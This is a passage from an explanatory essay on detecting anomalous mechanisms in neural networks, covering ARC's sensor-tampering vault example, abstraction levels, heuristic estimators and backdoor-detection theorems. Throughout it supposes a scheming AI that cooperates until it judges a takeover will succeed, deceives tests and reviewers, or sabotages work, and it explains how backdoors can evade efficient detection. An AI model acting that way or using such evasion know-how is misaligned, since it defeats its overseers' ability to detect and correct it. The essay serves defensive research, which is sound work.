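*Abstraction Selection in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar trade-off for agents that learn from limited data. Finer abstractions have less approximation error because they merge fewer situations that really differ, but more estimation error because less data falls into each abstract state. The paper's algorithm uses statistical tests to balance the two. Tests on trusted inputs would help little in the vault, however. They could justify splitting "diamond on camera" only if the data showed a difference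 within that group, and trusted inputs contain no screens.

### Coarser, finer, or neither

As before, abstraction A is coarser than B (and B is finer than A) if one can compute A's variables from B's. This means that A merges every pair of states that B merges:

B(s) = B(t) implies A(s) = A(t)

Making an abstraction finer can therefore split groups of states but never merge them.

Which details an abstraction keeps matters more than how much detail it keeps. For many pairs of abstractions, neither is coarser than the other. "The diamond is in the vault" groups the screen with the open theft, while "the diamond is on camera" groups the screen with the safe diamond. Each has two values, and neither can be computed from the other. An engineer who starts with "on camera" could add the brightness of the image and the diamond's position and colour in it without separating the screen from the real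 diamond. Adding "in the vault" alone would separate them.

An abstraction can also be too coarse in time. In the *Research agenda*, each abstract step corresponds to one step of the network, and Jenner lists this as a limitation because one abstract step often covers several detailed ones. But a detector that skips steps can miss changes that cancel out. If one layer of the three-number network raised the score by 2 and the next lowered it by 2, a detector that compared only every second layer would find no error.

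### The scheming AI at different levels

The level of detail in a description of an AI system changes what a detector can find. Jenner gives the example of a scheming AI system that behaves well until it expects a takeover to succeed. Each description of this system in the table adds detail to the one above it.

| Description of the system's internal state | True in training | True in a takeover attempt |
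|---|---|---|
| It is producing an output | yes | yes |
| It is choosing the output that best serves its goals | yes | yes |
| It also believes that a takeover would succeed now | no | yes |
| It believes this because the monitoring is switched off | no | in some attempts |
| Its activations have exactly these values | in one run at most | in one run at most |

As an abstraction becomes more detailed, it first distinguishes training from a takeover attempt when it includes the system's belief about success. If it also includes the reasons for that belief, it still distinguishes the two, but it divides training into many cases, such as runs where the system expects to fail because a human is watching and runs where it expects to fail because it has no network access. A new but harmless reason for expecting failure might then trigger an alarm, and at the level of individual activations, every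 run is new.

The belief is the right level of abstraction only for detecting takeover attempts. A system that expects a takeover to fail might cooperate honestly or quietly sabotage its work, and "it believes that a takeover would fail" covers both. Using this system's training runs as the trusted set is also questionable, because the system was already scheming when it produced them. The detector would learn to treat scheming as normal and flag only actions that follow from it.

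### When is an abstraction fine enough?

The ladder suggests a criterion: an abstraction is fine enough if no abstract state contains both a safe case and an unsafe one. In symbols, whenever A(s) = A(t), the states s and t are either both safe or both unsafe. (If the danger shows only over several steps, the same condition applies to sequences of abstract states.)

Suppose an abstraction meets this criterion, every trusted input is safe, and the detector flags any abstract state that no trusted input reached. The detector then catches every unsafe case, because an unsafe case can't share an abstract state with a trusted one. It may also flag safe cases whose abstract states no trusted input reached, and the criterion doesn't limit how many of these false alarms there are.

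If an abstraction meets the criterion, so does every finer one. The coarsest that meets it has only two values, "safe" and "unsafe". An abstraction with a million states can still fail if any of those states includes both safe and unsafe cases.

The engineer cannot check the criterion without knowing which cases are unsafe. If an untrusted input x reaches the same abstract state as a trusted input, the criterion fails when x is unsafe and may hold when x is safe. The network, the abstraction and the trusted inputs are the same in both cases, so the engineer cannot calculate from them whether the criterion holds. Someone would have to find out whether x is safe, and supervisors who could do that for every input would not need the detector.

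The engineer can still refute an abstraction with a single known counterexample. They could also stage 300 thefts with screens and check whether any shares an abstract state with a safe case. If none does, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of such thefts would. But this covers only the type of theft they staged, and a theft that uses a convincing fake diamond might still share an abstract state with a safe case. Staging is even less informative for the scheming system. If it recognises a staged opportunity, it will believe that a takeover would fail, so the test will never produce the state the engineer wanted to examine.

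So the engineer has to choose a level by some other standard, one that does not require labels for the unsafe cases.

### Keeping what a decision needs

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose actions that earn reward, has a well-developed theory of which situations can be merged. The field describes a problem by its states, the available actions, the reward for each action and the chances of reaching each next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it.

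Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarises their 2006 classification of abstractions by what they preserve. The table lists the abstractions from finest to coarsest, assuming that each merges as many states as it can.

| What the abstraction preserves | Does planning with it always find a best policy? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and the chances of reaching each next abstract state | yes |
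| The value of every action under every policy | yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | yes |
| The best action and its value | yes |
| The best action only | no |

An abstraction that preserves the best action can still be too coarse for planning. Suppose a guard should lock the door at midnight whether or not the diamond is still there. The coarsest abstraction that preserves the best action merges these two situations, even though one is worth 10 units of reward and the other nothing. Earlier in the evening, the guard can give up 1 unit of reward to protect the diamond, or do nothing and lose it. Under the abstraction, both choices seem to lead to the same state at midnight, so the planner chooses to do nothing and loses the diamond. Walsh and colleagues give a grid-world example in which this kind of abstraction kept only one of the agent's two coordinates, and planning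 with it failed. When the abstraction also preserved the best action's value, it kept both coordinates and planning worked.

In the vault example, whether an abstraction separates the diamond from the screen depends on the reward. If the reward is for a picture of a diamond, and no action or later event would make the pictures differ, all five abstractions merge the two. If the screen has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling over, the expected rewards differ slightly, and the four finer abstractions keep them apart. An abstraction used in practice may still merge them. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstractions merge only fully identical situations, so they don't help where no two situations are exactly alike. They study approximate abstractions instead, but a tolerance wide enough to ignore harmless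 differences could also merge the diamond with a screen that rarely falls.

In the scheming case, we can take the system's own goals as the reward. While the system waits, its best action is to cooperate, whether a takeover is hopeless or only a day away. An abstraction that preserves only the best action merges these situations. One that also preserves the action's value separates them, because the expected reward is higher when a takeover is near, and it could do so before the attack begins. But the engineer would have to know what the system wants, which the system has reason to conceal. Similarly, rewarding the presence of the diamond makes the theory give the right answer, but the owner can apply it only if they can already tell whether the diamond is there.

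### Measuring what an abstraction loses

One could instead accept an imperfect abstraction and measure its error. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with El Niño. Researchers had reduced wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across the equatorial Pacific to one wind variable and one temperature variable. They required each setting of the wind variable to have the same effect on the temperature variable, whichever pattern of individual winds produced that setting. The resulting model was useful, although its predictions were only approximately right.

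However, a low consistency error does not show that an abstraction is at the right level. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) describes a laboratory that simplifies its model of smoking and lung cancer. One simplified model has an error of about 0.385, whereas keeping everything or keeping nothing gives an error of zero. In between, making an abstraction coarser can raise the error or lower it, so an engineer can't find the right level by adding detail until the error falls. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) also warned against relying on consistency alone and tentatively proposed a measure of lost information.

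Zennaro and colleagues define four measures, one of which tests whether the abstract model can stand in for the detailed one. It translates an intervention into the abstract model, runs that model, translates the result back into detailed states, and compares this with what the detailed model would have produced. Several detailed states can correspond to one abstract state, so the return translation spreads the probability evenly over them.

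In the vault example, the diamond is certainly safe on a quiet night. If the abstraction keeps only "on camera", the round trip gives equal chances that the diamond is safe and that there is a screen. The loss is 0.56 on the paper's measure of distance (the Jensen–Shannon distance, here with logarithms to base 2), where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If the abstraction keeps only "in the vault", it reproduces the quiet night perfectly, but it turns an open theft into an even chance of an open theft or a screen, also a loss of 0.56. Zennaro and colleagues score an abstraction by its worst result, so the two abstractions tie. The measure correctly shows that both lose something, but it doesn't rank the "in the vault" abstraction higher, even though only that one would catch the tampering.

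It would do no better with the scheming system. In a network with thousands of variables, dropping the belief about a takeover might count as no greater a loss than dropping the choice between two synonyms.

A simulation by Zennaro and colleagues shows that the choice of measure matters. They chose one abstraction for its low consistency error and another for its low information loss, and used each to predict a health index and the risk of a car accident. The first matched the detailed model's health index to within 0.007, while the second was off by up to 0.118. For car accidents, the detailed model gave probabilities of 0.679 without smoking and 0.766 with it. The first abstraction gave 0.256 and 0.341, and the second gave 0.427 and 0.680. An abstraction can therefore be badly wrong about a later consequence even when it is almost exact about the variable it tracks.

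An abstraction's accuracy also depends on the interventions used to choose it. In a second simulation, the researchers chose an abstraction that performed well over a broad set of interventions, and its predictions for the one intervention of interest were off by 0.22 to 0.28. When they chose it using a set aimed at that intervention, the errors fell to between 0.11 and 0.18. Engineers should therefore test the interventions that matter for safety, but to list them, they need some idea of what the danger looks like.

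### Fitting the cause to the effect

Stephen Yablo, whose example of the pecking bird came up earlier, argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include enough detail to bring the effect about and no more. James Woodward put a similar idea in terms of variables. In his version, the cause should take different values where the effect would differ, and the same value where the effect would be the same.

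The idea works well on the scheming ladder. Suppose the effect is the system attacking its operators. "It pursues its goals" is too coarse a cause, because that was also true when it didn't attack. The exact activations are too fine, because the system would have attacked with slightly different ones. "It believes that a takeover would succeed now" is about right.

We got that answer because we named the attack as the effect. If we had asked why the system produces outputs that its supervisors approve of, "it pursues its goals" might have been proportional. In the vault, the proportional cause of a picture of a diamond is "the diamond is safe or there is a screen", but a detector has to distinguish those two cases. If the effect is instead that the owner can sell the diamond tomorrow, the proportional cause is that the diamond is in the vault. To find a useful level of abstraction, the engineer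 has to name an effect that differs between safe and unsafe cases. This may be easier than describing every way of tampering, because many different thefts have the same effect on the owner. But the network also has to compute something about that effect, and the training data has to distinguish the effect from the picture.

Geiger and colleagues argue that the best level of abstraction for an explanation depends on the goals and background knowledge of the person who needs it. They follow Woodward in holding that an explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome and answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, one can describe stochastic gradient descent, a standard method for training networks, by naming the general method, specifying a particular variant, or giving a Python program with every setting filled in.

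They also think a good explanation should predict behaviour in new circumstances, but this standard can mislead a detector. In the three-state vault model, the variable that better predicts the picture does not reveal the theft.

### Watching several levels at once

If no single level is clearly right, the engineer could monitor several and raise an alarm when any of them looks abnormal. One detector could track the scheming system's goals, another its belief about a takeover, and a third its activations. Comparing the alarms would also help explain the anomaly. An alarm about the belief but not the goals would suggest that the system has found a new opportunity and that its goals haven't changed.

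Using more detectors produces more false alarms if their thresholds stay the same. Suppose that normal inputs trigger each detector independently 1 per cent of the time, and that an anomaly shifts one monitored variable at one level by 3 standard deviations. The engineer can accept the extra false alarms, or raise the thresholds to keep the total false-alarm rate at 1 per cent and miss more anomalies.

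| Levels monitored | False alarms with thresholds unchanged | Anomalies caught with total false alarms held at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the right one) | 1% | 75% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 20 | 18% | 39% |
| 100 | 63% | 24% |

These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve and that only high scores trigger an alarm. Real levels overlap, so their false alarms would often coincide and the total would rise more slowly. Even the stricter thresholds used with 100 levels would catch a large shift of 6 standard deviations about 99 per cent of the time.

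Even with a 1 per cent false-positive rate, false alarms can far outnumber real detections when the danger is rare. If one input in 100,000 belongs to a takeover attempt, a detector that catches 75 per cent of such inputs will raise about 1,300 false alarms for each one it catches.

In the vault example, the engineer can catch the screen by checking "in the vault" and "on camera" together, although each value is common on its own. But checking combinations amounts to using a finer abstraction. Twenty such variables have over a million combinations, so 10,000 trusted inputs would leave most of them uncovered. And if none of the variables differs between the screen and the diamond, checking them together will not help.

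### Searching for an explanation that fails

On the trusted inputs, "in the vault" and "on camera" explain the picture equally well. Every method so far either leaves this tie unresolved or needs extra knowledge to resolve it. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, proposed a more cautious approach, which is to raise an alarm if any explanation covers the trusted inputs but not the new one. In the vault example, this approach would raise an alarm on the input with the screen because "in the vault" fails there, even though "on camera" still works.

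ARC describes a simple version in which the camera can show a diamond for several separate reasons, each responsible for a known share of the trusted cases. The engineer doesn't know which reasons are bad, but has chosen the trusted cases carefully enough to be confident that the bad reasons together account for less than a small share ε of them. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases could then be the complete set of good ones. Given a new input, the method searches for such a set that doesn't explain why the camera shows a diamond on that input.

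Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in 96.75 per cent of trusted cases, a lock stops the thief in 3 per cent, a guard dog does so in 0.15 per cent, and unnoticed tampering accounts for the remaining 0.1 per cent. If ε is 0.2 per cent, a set of reasons must cover at least 99.8 per cent of cases. The reasons other than tampering cover 99.9 per cent, so the search flags a new input where the tampering involves a screen. It does not flag an input where the lock stops the thief, because the other reasons cover only 97 per cent. But it does flag an input where the guard dog stops the thief, because the other reasons cover 99.85 per cent.

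ARC regards false alarms of this sort as mild and manageable. In its example, there are a billion equally common types of object permanence and ε is one in a billion, so any single type looks as suspicious as tampering. It suggests lowering ε or asking the AI for plans whose reasons are distributed more like the normal ones. But a long tail of rare reasons could still cause frequent false alarms. If a thousand harmless reasons each account for 0.01 per cent of normal cases, an ε of 0.2 per cent flags all of them, which is 10 per cent of normal inputs. Lowering ε below 0.01 per cent would prevent this, but the engineer would then have to be sure that bad reasons are rarer still in the trusted set.

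In the scheming case, the search can reach a finer abstraction by itself. "It pursues its goals" covers both training and the attack, so the search doesn't flag the attack. "It pursues its goals and believes that a takeover would fail" covers training but not the attack, so the search flags it. But nothing in the idea makes the search stop there. "It pursues its goals and its activations are not exactly these" also covers every training run and excludes the new input, whatever that input is. ARC recognises this danger and requires the possible explanations to resemble a selection of terms from a sum, rather than a classifier that can pick out individual cases as good or bad. Somebody still has to decide what counts as one term, which again raises the question of how fine the abstraction must be.

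A new defence against theft is also an unfamiliar reason for the diamond to appear safe. ARC doubts that this problem can be fixed with only one sensor, because the method cannot identify which point along the chain of causes the owner cares about. If there is a camera and a pressure plate, ARC suggests looking for the point where the causes of the two readings meet. The explanation would still have to account for as little as possible of the agreement between the sensors, but it would also have to account for each reading on the new input separately.

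If a clever defence saved the diamond, any explanation of the separate readings has to include the defence keeping the diamond safe. The diamond's safety also explains why the two readings agree, so the search doesn't flag the input. If a robber tampered with both sensors, an explanation can include how the tampering affected each sensor without including it as a reason the readings agree. The agreement is then unexplained, and the search flags the input. ARC considers this plausible for the simple kinds of explanation it was studying, but has mostly set the idea aside until it has a better account of what explanations are.

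For the scheming system, the two sensors might be an automated test and a human reviewer. On trusted inputs, both approve because the work is good. If the system deceived each of them separately, the search could flag it. But a system that did good work until it attacked would pass both checks for the normal reason, because its intentions would affect the approvals only through the quality of the work.

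Like exclusion fine-tuning, the search fails if the network handles tampering and normal operation the same way, because any selection of terms that covers the trusted inputs will then also cover the tampered one.

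## Can two different mechanisms be impossible to tell apart?

Adding detail to an abstraction exposes an anomaly only if someone can find a variable that differs between the anomaly and normal operation, and can compute it in a reasonable time. A network might reach the same output by two clearly different mechanisms, with no practical way to tell which one was active on a given input. In that case, adding detail would not expose the anomaly, even with access to every activation.

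### Numbers that pass for the wrong reason

The best-known candidate, which Paul Christiano describes in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, comes from number theory. A prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime without looking for divisors. It picks a random number a that is smaller than n, raises it to the power n, and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes.

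Every prime passes for every choice of a, while most other numbers soon fail. For example, if n = 15 and a = 2, then 2¹⁵ = 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2 when divided by 15. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

This follows from Fermat's little theorem. If p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For the three prime factors of 561, which are 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of these primes that does not divide a, and multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder. If the prime does divide a, both remainders are zero. Since a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder for all three primes, they also do so when divided by the product of the primes, 561.

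A number n passes for every a if it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself, while a Carmichael number meets it through a coincidence among several factors. ARC compares this coincidence to a cancellation, in which the factors of n have no visible effect on a test that should react to them.

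In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to sensors that show happy people, primes correspond to people who are really happy, and Carmichael numbers correspond to tampering. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers, so a passing number picked at random is rarely a Carmichael number. Searching for a passing number with an extra property can make a Carmichael number much more likely. Suppose we ask an AI for a number above 3 that always passes the Fermat test and whose digits add up to a multiple of 3. Any such number is divisible by 3 and therefore not prime, so the AI can only satisfy the request with a Carmichael number, such as 561.

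### A finer test

The Rabin–Miller test can distinguish the two cases using intermediate values. For n = 561, n − 1 = 16 × 35, so we start with the remainder of 2³⁵ divided by 561 and square it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder each time. The table compares the resulting sequence with the one for the prime 577, where n − 1 = 64 × 9 and the sequence starts from 2⁹.

| Number | Remainders | Last value before 1 |
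|---|---|---|
| 561 (Carmichael) | 263, 166, 67, 1 | 67 |
| 577 (prime) | 512, 186, 553, 576, 1 | 576, which is n − 1 |

Both sequences reach 1, so both numbers pass the Fermat test for a = 2. But 67² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If n is prime, the only square roots of 1 modulo n are 1 and n − 1, because n must divide x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) for any such root x, and a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 must be composite. The root 67 can also be used to find factors of 561, because 66 and 561 share the divisor 33, and 68 and 561 share the divisor 17.

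An abstraction that keeps only the verdict groups 561 with the primes, but adding the intermediate values distinguishes it from them. Whether a network computes those values depends on how it does the arithmetic. One standard way to compute 2⁵⁶¹ modulo 561 raises the exponent through 1, 2, 4, 8, 17, 35, 70, 140, 280 and 561, so the intermediate values include 263, 166, 67 and 1. Another computes 2¹, 2², 2⁴ and so on up to 2⁵¹², then multiplies the four powers whose exponents add up to 561. Both methods give the same verdict on every number, but 67 never appears in the second calculation.

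With the first method, an engineer whose trusted inputs were all primes might notice that whenever squaring a value other than 1 gives 1, that value is n − 1. A detector that checked for this would flag 561. With the second method, the engineer would have to think of an extra calculation that the network never performs.

### Why nobody may find the finer test

A good test for primes exists, so the example does not show that two mechanisms can be impossible to distinguish. Christiano worries that a training process might find the Fermat test without there being any automatic way to find a better one. People knew the Fermat test long before they discovered the stronger tests in the 1970s. A general method for improving a detector would have to rediscover those tests without using any facts about numbers.

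The stronger tests are also more complicated. A randomised version of the AKS test, for instance, checks whether the polynomials (a + X)ⁿ and a + Xⁿ have the same coefficients, up to multiples of n, as they do when n is prime. For n = 561 and a = 1, the coefficient of X³ in the first polynomial leaves a remainder of 187 instead of 0. The full polynomial has too many terms to write out for a large n, so the test treats Xʳ as 1 for some small r, which keeps the calculation short.

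These tests look somewhat like the Fermat test, but ARC sees no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into either of them automatically. One hope is to describe a stronger test by specifying which parts of the Fermat test to randomize. If that description needed fewer additional parameters than the Fermat test, learning the stronger test might not be much harder than learning the original. Christiano thinks this could work for AKS in particular, though one of the two tests might still be much easier to learn by gradient descent.

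ARC's preferred plan relies on the conjecture that an efficient procedure can distinguish any two sufficiently different mechanisms. In support of this, Christiano knew of no case where a function could produce the same output in two clearly distinct ways and no known efficient method could tell them apart. It would also be odd if a hidden structure affected a network's output but could not be detected.

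Some mathematical calculations show that a structure exists without identifying it. For example, to find out whether a group of workers can each take a different job they are qualified for, we can make a square table of workers and jobs, with a random number wherever a worker is qualified for a job and zero elsewhere, then compute its determinant. If the determinant isn't zero, a suitable assignment exists, but we can't tell from the determinant which worker should take which job.

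The conjecture also covers every possible circuit, so it would have consequences in number theory and many other fields. Few people have looked for counterexamples, and finding one would be hard because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. Christiano guessed there was about a 20 per cent chance that some formal version is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

If no efficient test can tell two mechanisms apart, the problem would extend well beyond anomaly detection. Rewarding a model for reporting tampering honestly would not work, however strong the reward, if gradient descent cannot learn to recognise tampering. Interpretability would not help either, since understanding a network does not supply an efficient test where none exists. In a sense, the AI itself would not know whether it was tampering. ARC considers this situation extremely strange but worth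 ruling out.

### Defining the normal reason

Stating the conjecture precisely requires a definition of the reason a network behaves well. ARC's attempt at one uses a heuristic estimator. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a hypothetical algorithm that estimates a mathematical quantity from a set of arguments about it. G(Y | Π) denotes the estimate of Y given the arguments Π.

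In their example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information about the digits, each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, which is exact.

For anomaly detection, let M be a network and let L(x, M(x)) be its loss on an input x, where a low loss means that the output looks good. The method has two steps:

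1. Find arguments Π that explain the good performance on trusted inputs, so that G(average loss | Π) is correctly low.
2. For a new input x\* on which the loss is also low, compute G(L(x\*, M(x\*)) | Π).

If the second estimate is low, the explanation for the trusted inputs also covers the new one. If it is high, the network did well for a reason that Π leaves out, and the input is a mechanistic anomaly. For example, a financial assistant might normally score well by making good investments, but score well on one input by laundering money in a way the loss function misses.

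To apply this to the Fermat test, we set the loss to 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail. For trusted primes, Π is the rule that primes always pass. An estimator given that 561 is composite would have no basis for predicting the right remainder, so it might treat all 561 remainders as equally likely. Its estimated loss would then be about 0.998, while the true loss is 0, so it would flag 561. But for a number with hundreds of digits, the estimator would first have to determine whether the number is prime, because Π applies only to primes. The definition therefore specifies what a detector should compute but doesn't guarantee that the computation is efficient.

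No satisfactory estimator exists yet. Christiano and colleagues want the estimator, G, to respect proofs and to be linear, meaning that its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates. Algorithms with serious flaws can meet both requirements, so they looked for a third, that G should not be able to predict its own errors. None of their formal versions of this third requirement worked well. In one simple problem, computing the natural combination of two estimates exactly was #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which researchers do not expect a fast algorithm. They also lack a way to handle cherry-picked arguments, such as one that adds up all the positive terms in a sum and ignores the negative ones.

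They then turned to modelling a network's activations layer by layer. The training loss would probably reward both consistency between the models of successive layers and a good explanation of the behaviour. This resembles Jenner's combination of a consistency condition with a requirement to predict chosen outputs, so it could have some of the same blind spots.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

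Backdoors offer a way to study detection without first defining a mechanism. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, analyse a game over a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a small share ε of inputs overall.
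4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function. The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of f and f\*. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 there and an f\* that outputs 1 at some random other place. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would almost always see a function whose single 1 is somewhere other than the input in question, and could do no better than guess.

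With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on ε and on the class's VC dimension d, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender can be nearly certain of winning if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The best achievable probability of winning is provably at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or one half if that is larger. If d is 1,000, the defender can win at least 98.5 per cent of the time when ε is 1 in a million, but the attacker can hold the defender to almost exactly 50 per cent when ε is 1 in 1,000.

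To win, the defender learns several new functions, each from a fresh set of samples of the function it was given, and takes a majority vote of their outputs on the suspect input. If the vote differs from the given function's output, the defender raises an alarm. Each set of samples is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f\* differ, so the new functions imitate f even when the samples come from f\*.

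Practical defenders need methods that run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in a class, that class also has an efficient defence. The reverse is not always true, so detecting a backdoor can be easier than learning the function.

Backdoors can be much easier to detect in decision trees. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and follows branches to a leaf, which gives the answer. On uniformly random inputs, a path that checks k different bits leads to its leaf with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long path in either the original tree or the backdoored one, and a random trigger is unlikely to have had a long path in the original. The defender can therefore measure the input's path through the given tree and raise an alarm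 if it is long. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and a 1 per cent error rate, the rule in the proof raises an alarm at 17 or more bits, provided that ε is below one in ten billion. The check takes about as long as running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it uses how the function computes its answer. But a similar idea fails for Boolean formulas, which combine bits with AND and OR. One might hope to catch a trigger by checking whether any gate, one of these AND or OR operations, receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this. With four bits, the original function is "x₃ and x₄", and the backdoored one is

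((x₁ or x₄x₂)x₂ or x₄x₃)x₃

where writing two terms together means "and". The two agree except on the input 1, 1, 1, 0, where the original gives 0 and the backdoored formula gives 1. The same pattern extends to any number of bits. However long the formula is, every gate receives every possible combination of inputs on at least one in eight random inputs, so nothing looks unusual at any single gate, even on the trigger.

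Looking at two values together would expose this backdoor. With 21 bits, the running value at the end of the formula is 1 while the last bit is 0 on only one input in about two million, the trigger. A defender who monitors single gates is in the same position as an engineer who scores abstract variables one at a time. Checking every pair would work here, but in another formula the trigger might show up only in combinations of more than two values. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting formulas before checking them, because in an equivalent, simpler version of this one, a single gate behaves unusually on the trigger.

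### A backdoor that no fast defender can find

Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, have no efficient defence if two standard cryptographic tools exist. One is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The other is an obfuscator, which rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits it started from.

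The attacker chooses a secret key, uses it to build a circuit that turns each input into a random-looking bit, and obfuscates the circuit to get f. After the trigger is picked at random, the attacker "punctures" the key, producing a version that works on every other input but reveals nothing useful about the bit at the trigger. To make f\*, the attacker builds a circuit from the punctured key, writes in the wrong bit for the trigger, and obfuscates the circuit.

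The defender's difficulty can be explained with a third circuit that has the punctured key and the correct bit written in. This circuit behaves exactly like f, so after obfuscation no efficient defender can distinguish the two. It differs from f\* only in the bit for the trigger, and without the full key, both the right bit and the wrong bit look random to an efficient defender. An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than 50 per cent at telling f from f\*, which differ on just one input. A defender with unlimited time would almost always succeed.

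This does not refute the conjecture about distinct mechanisms. For any particular f\*, a very simple check of whether the input equals x\* distinguishes the backdoor from normal operation, but the defender has no efficient way to find that check. The theorem is therefore closer to Christiano's second worry, that a good discriminator might exist without anyone being able to find it.

### What the theorems imply for trained networks

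ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* relates the game to a model that behaves well in training but acts against its operators when an input contains a clue that training is over. The fully cooperative model is f, the deceptive one is f\*, and the input with the clue is the trigger.

The negative result rules out an efficient detector that works on every possible circuit, so any efficient detector for neural networks has to rely on something that distinguishes them from worst-case circuits. It does not show that trained networks contain undetectable backdoors. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated circuit with a punctured key, but it could obfuscate a network in a looser sense, and most networks remain hard to understand even for specialists.

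Two mechanisms can also differ in their history. In the construction, a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger, because the key reveals the correct bit. ARC suggests that training records might help in a similar way, since developers can observe the data and the whole training process as well as the finished model. No theorem yet shows that these records are enough for detection.

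The positive results apply less well to deceptive models than they first seem to. It is reasonable to assume that ε is small, because training would have removed frequent misbehaviour. But the voting strategy relies on the trigger being chosen at random, so that the samples used to learn new functions probably miss it. A deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about whether it is still in training, and a new model trained in a similar way could become deceptive for the same reasons. ARC has more hope for mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of the computation used to infer that training is over.

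The game also differs from the vault problem because the defender wins by noticing that f\* gives a different answer from f, whereas measurement tampering in the vault produces the same good-looking result for a different reason. To fit tampering into the game, f would have to be a model that proposes an honest plan on the same input, and someone would have to define that model.

Detecting an anomalous mechanism on a specific input is at least easier than finding it by inspecting the model in advance. Shafi Goldwasser and others earlier showed how to plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection can find, even with full access to the model's weights. They also showed that averaging the model's answers over small random changes to an input can neutralise such a backdoor if the model is smooth enough.

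### Harmful anomalies and harmless novelty

Even a perfect method for telling mechanisms apart would not settle which differences should raise an alarm. Daniel Filan raised this problem in an interview with Mark Xu, an ARC researcher, using the example of an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and plans to take over on day 50. One could say that it follows the same procedure throughout. Xu replied that an explanation of its good behaviour in training would have to include the date check always giving the same result. On day 50 the check gives a different result, so the explanation no longer holds and the detector raises an alarm.

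Xu acknowledges that this rule could flag too much. For example, if the year was never 2024 in training, an AI that sees the date 2024 has also encountered a new value of something that used to be constant. But if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones, he thinks a detector can flag everything new, because with a million trusted samples the false-alarm rate should be about one in a million. That estimate holds for any single type of harmless event, but many rare types together could again make the total rate much higher.

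If the distribution changes, a detector can no longer simply flag everything new. Xu hopes that a network using the same algorithm to add larger numbers than before will count as doing the same thing. Likewise, an AI journalist could report on an unprecedented coup in its usual way without triggering an alarm, but would trigger one if it started inventing facts. Filan answered that some new situations call for new thinking, as when somebody learns chess. A description general enough to cover the old thinking and the new might also cover an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over. Xu called this an extremely valid objection.

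Without a working algorithm, it is hard to predict how often harmless novelty would cause alarms. A burglar using a new model of drill might trigger one, or it might take something far stranger. If a scheming AI had already sabotaged its work in small ways during training, the trusted inputs would contain precedents for a larger betrayal.

One could try to avoid the question by defining an anomaly as a disagreement with a second model. In what Christiano and colleagues call safe distillation, developers trust a slow network and want to know when a fast one would give a different answer, without running the slow one. They would look for arguments that explain why the two agree on ordinary inputs, then use the fast network's internal computation to estimate the slow network's answer on a new input. This defines an anomaly, but the two networks may have little in common internally. A fast chess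 program might choose moves by recognising patterns, while a slow one searches through every continuation. They could agree on most moves even if no part of one corresponded to a part of the other, and the fast program's computation would then provide little evidence about the slow program's answer.

Another approach relies on the fact that incomplete tampering tends to make sensors disagree. Suppose a plan involves hacking two cameras, and we ask the model what would happen if each hack were independently left out with probability one half. Half the time, exactly one hack remains, and one camera shows a diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. Leaving out parts of an honest plan might let the thief succeed, but both cameras would then show the empty pedestal.

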